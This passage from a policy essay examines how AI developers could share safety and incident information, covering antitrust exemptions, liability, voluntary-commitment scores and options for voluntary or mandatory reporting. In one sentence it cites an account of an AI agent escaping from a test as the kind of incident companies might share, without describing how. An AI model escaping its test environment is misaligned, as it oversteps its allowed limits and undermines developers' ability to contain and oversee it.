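Much of the recent debate is about whether companies may agree to slow down, which is a separate question from whether they may share safety data. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that a September 2026 lawsuit accused the four companies of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. Companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration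 called this "moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. A debate in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also covered slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities.

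Courts are most suspicious of agreements that limit output, such as an agreement to delay products. Sharing an account of how an agent escaped from a test does not limit output, but a company's lawyers may still become wary of any safety meeting with competitors while a lawsuit over a delay agreement is under way. Some legislation also covers both activities. Representative Latta's proposal, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would exempt from antitrust law both the exchange of information about AI security risks and the coordination of strategies that involve delay. Combining them could reduce support for information sharing, which is less controversial.

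The U.S. Senate bill from Senators Schiff and Banks, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), is more cautious. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, a company facing a competition lawsuit would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for security. The exemption would not cover price-fixing or dividing up a market, and the attorney general could still ask a court to stop the conduct. Because the exemption would be a defence, it would make companies less likely to lose a case but might not prevent anyone from suing. The House version has five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics.

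The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a precedent, because it gives legal exemptions to companies that exchange information about cyber threats. ArcaMax reports that a bipartisan draft AI bill would extend the act through the 2035 financial year. The act could cover some attacks on AI companies, but it fits less well when a model makes a harmful mistake and no attacker is involved.

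None of these exemptions from competition law would stop an injured person from using a company's report in court. In the American offshore pilot, a law protected the original reports from subpoenas, and AI developers would need similar protection before they could be as candid.

The benefits are harder to measure than the risks. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and elsewhere ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among AI security priorities and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Some of the authors work for companies that sell AI security services, although they disclosed this and independent reviewers checked the paper. The ranking suggests that sharing would benefit the field as a whole, but an individual company could still prefer to leave it to others.

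Shared liability would give companies a stronger reason to take part. American nuclear operators share the cost of a major accident at any plant, which gives each one a reason to monitor the others, according to a post on the blog aashishreddy. An AI developer may suffer if a rival's disaster damages the industry's reputation, but it does not normally have to pay the rival's victims.

The premise therefore seems sound for quick warnings about attacks, which companies already exchange, but it is doubtful for candid accounts of a company's own failures, at least until the law offers more protection.

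### Whether weaker companies would join

IOGP began with 22 contributors, so an AI scheme would not need every developer at the start. The six members of the FMF are the obvious founders, but they may not be the companies that most need to improve.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House first obtained in 2023. One was to share information about risks with other companies and governments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The FMF's members took the top six places and all scored at least 60%, so the other ten companies must have averaged below 50%.

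Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Four of the 30 indicators concern information sharing, including whether a company has a forum for it, so FMF membership probably earned some points directly. The scores also measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero on protecting their models from theft, but a company with good security may prefer not to describe it. The study is stronger evidence of greater openness among FMF members than of greater safety, though a sharing scheme needs openness.

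Even the leading companies could learn from others. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practice from every framework would have scored 54%. The scores measure written promises rather than conduct, but they suggest that no company is ahead on everything.

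Persuading the rest to join may be difficult. SpaceXAI does not belong to the FMF, and neither do any startups or smaller companies, as Just Security points out. No Chinese developer is a member either. A weak AI developer that joined a group of seven or eight would be much easier to identify than an IOGP contributor, and larger companies competing for the same customers might learn about its problems.

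Publishing the names of contributors, as IOGP does, would put some pressure on developers that stay out. Insurers and large customers could add to it by asking whether a developer takes part. Making the accounts public would also let small companies learn from them without joining, though it would give those companies less reason to contribute. If the developers with the weakest safeguards still refused to take part, only a law could require them to report.

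### Three ways to organise the sharing

Supporters of industry-led sharing can point out that it already exists and that companies understand their own models better than any regulator does. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and apply a single approach in several countries. But they also note that a company can stay out, keep only part of a promise or carry it out in a way nobody can check. The White House created no way to monitor the 2023 commitments, so the researchers had to search companies' websites for evidence.

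The experience of other industries gives this position some support. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) used accident statistics, case histories and expert assessments to draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. They concluded that voluntary schemes can play an important role in AI safety. However, both industries also have powerful regulators, who can ground an aircraft or shut down a reactor. It is hard to know how well the voluntary schemes would have worked without them, and two of the paper's seven recommendations are for national regulators.

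Mandatory reporting would cover companies that refuse to join a voluntary scheme. A bipartisan bill in Congress would require frontier developers to report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Auditors licensed by the centre would look for critical safety incidents, and each violation could cost a company $1 million. Some in the industry object to the audits and the data-sharing requirements.

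Self-driving cars show the limits of a legal duty to report crashes. Sandhaus and colleagues found that companies share little beyond the required minimum and that the official forms omit much of what a designer would need to know. A regulator could ask for more detail, but it cannot easily make a company candid about its own mistakes. Without the legal duty, though, the public might not have even the basic crash reports.

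The third option is to keep sharing voluntary but have a government body run the scheme or a law protect the people who report. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports from pilots and other aviation workers. GovAI's proposed "safe harbours" are similar.

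Legal protection might help a careless company escape responsibility. A law could reduce this risk by protecting only the report, so that an injured person could not use it in court but could still rely on the company's original records and on witnesses. Protection would also do little for a company that did not want to report in the first place.

The best kind of scheme depends on the type of information. Serious incidents suit mandatory reporting, because anonymity would rarely work with so few developers and the public has a strong interest in knowing. Near misses suit protected voluntary reporting, since a company can easily avoid recording something that harmed nobody. The industry can exchange urgent warnings itself, because processing by a government office would delay them.

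A government body that collects the protected reports should not also punish companies. In American aviation, NASA runs the confidential reporting system and the FAA enforces the rules, so a pilot can admit a mistake to someone other than the regulator. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could not offer AI developers the same reassurance if it also received their mandatory reports and licensed their auditors.
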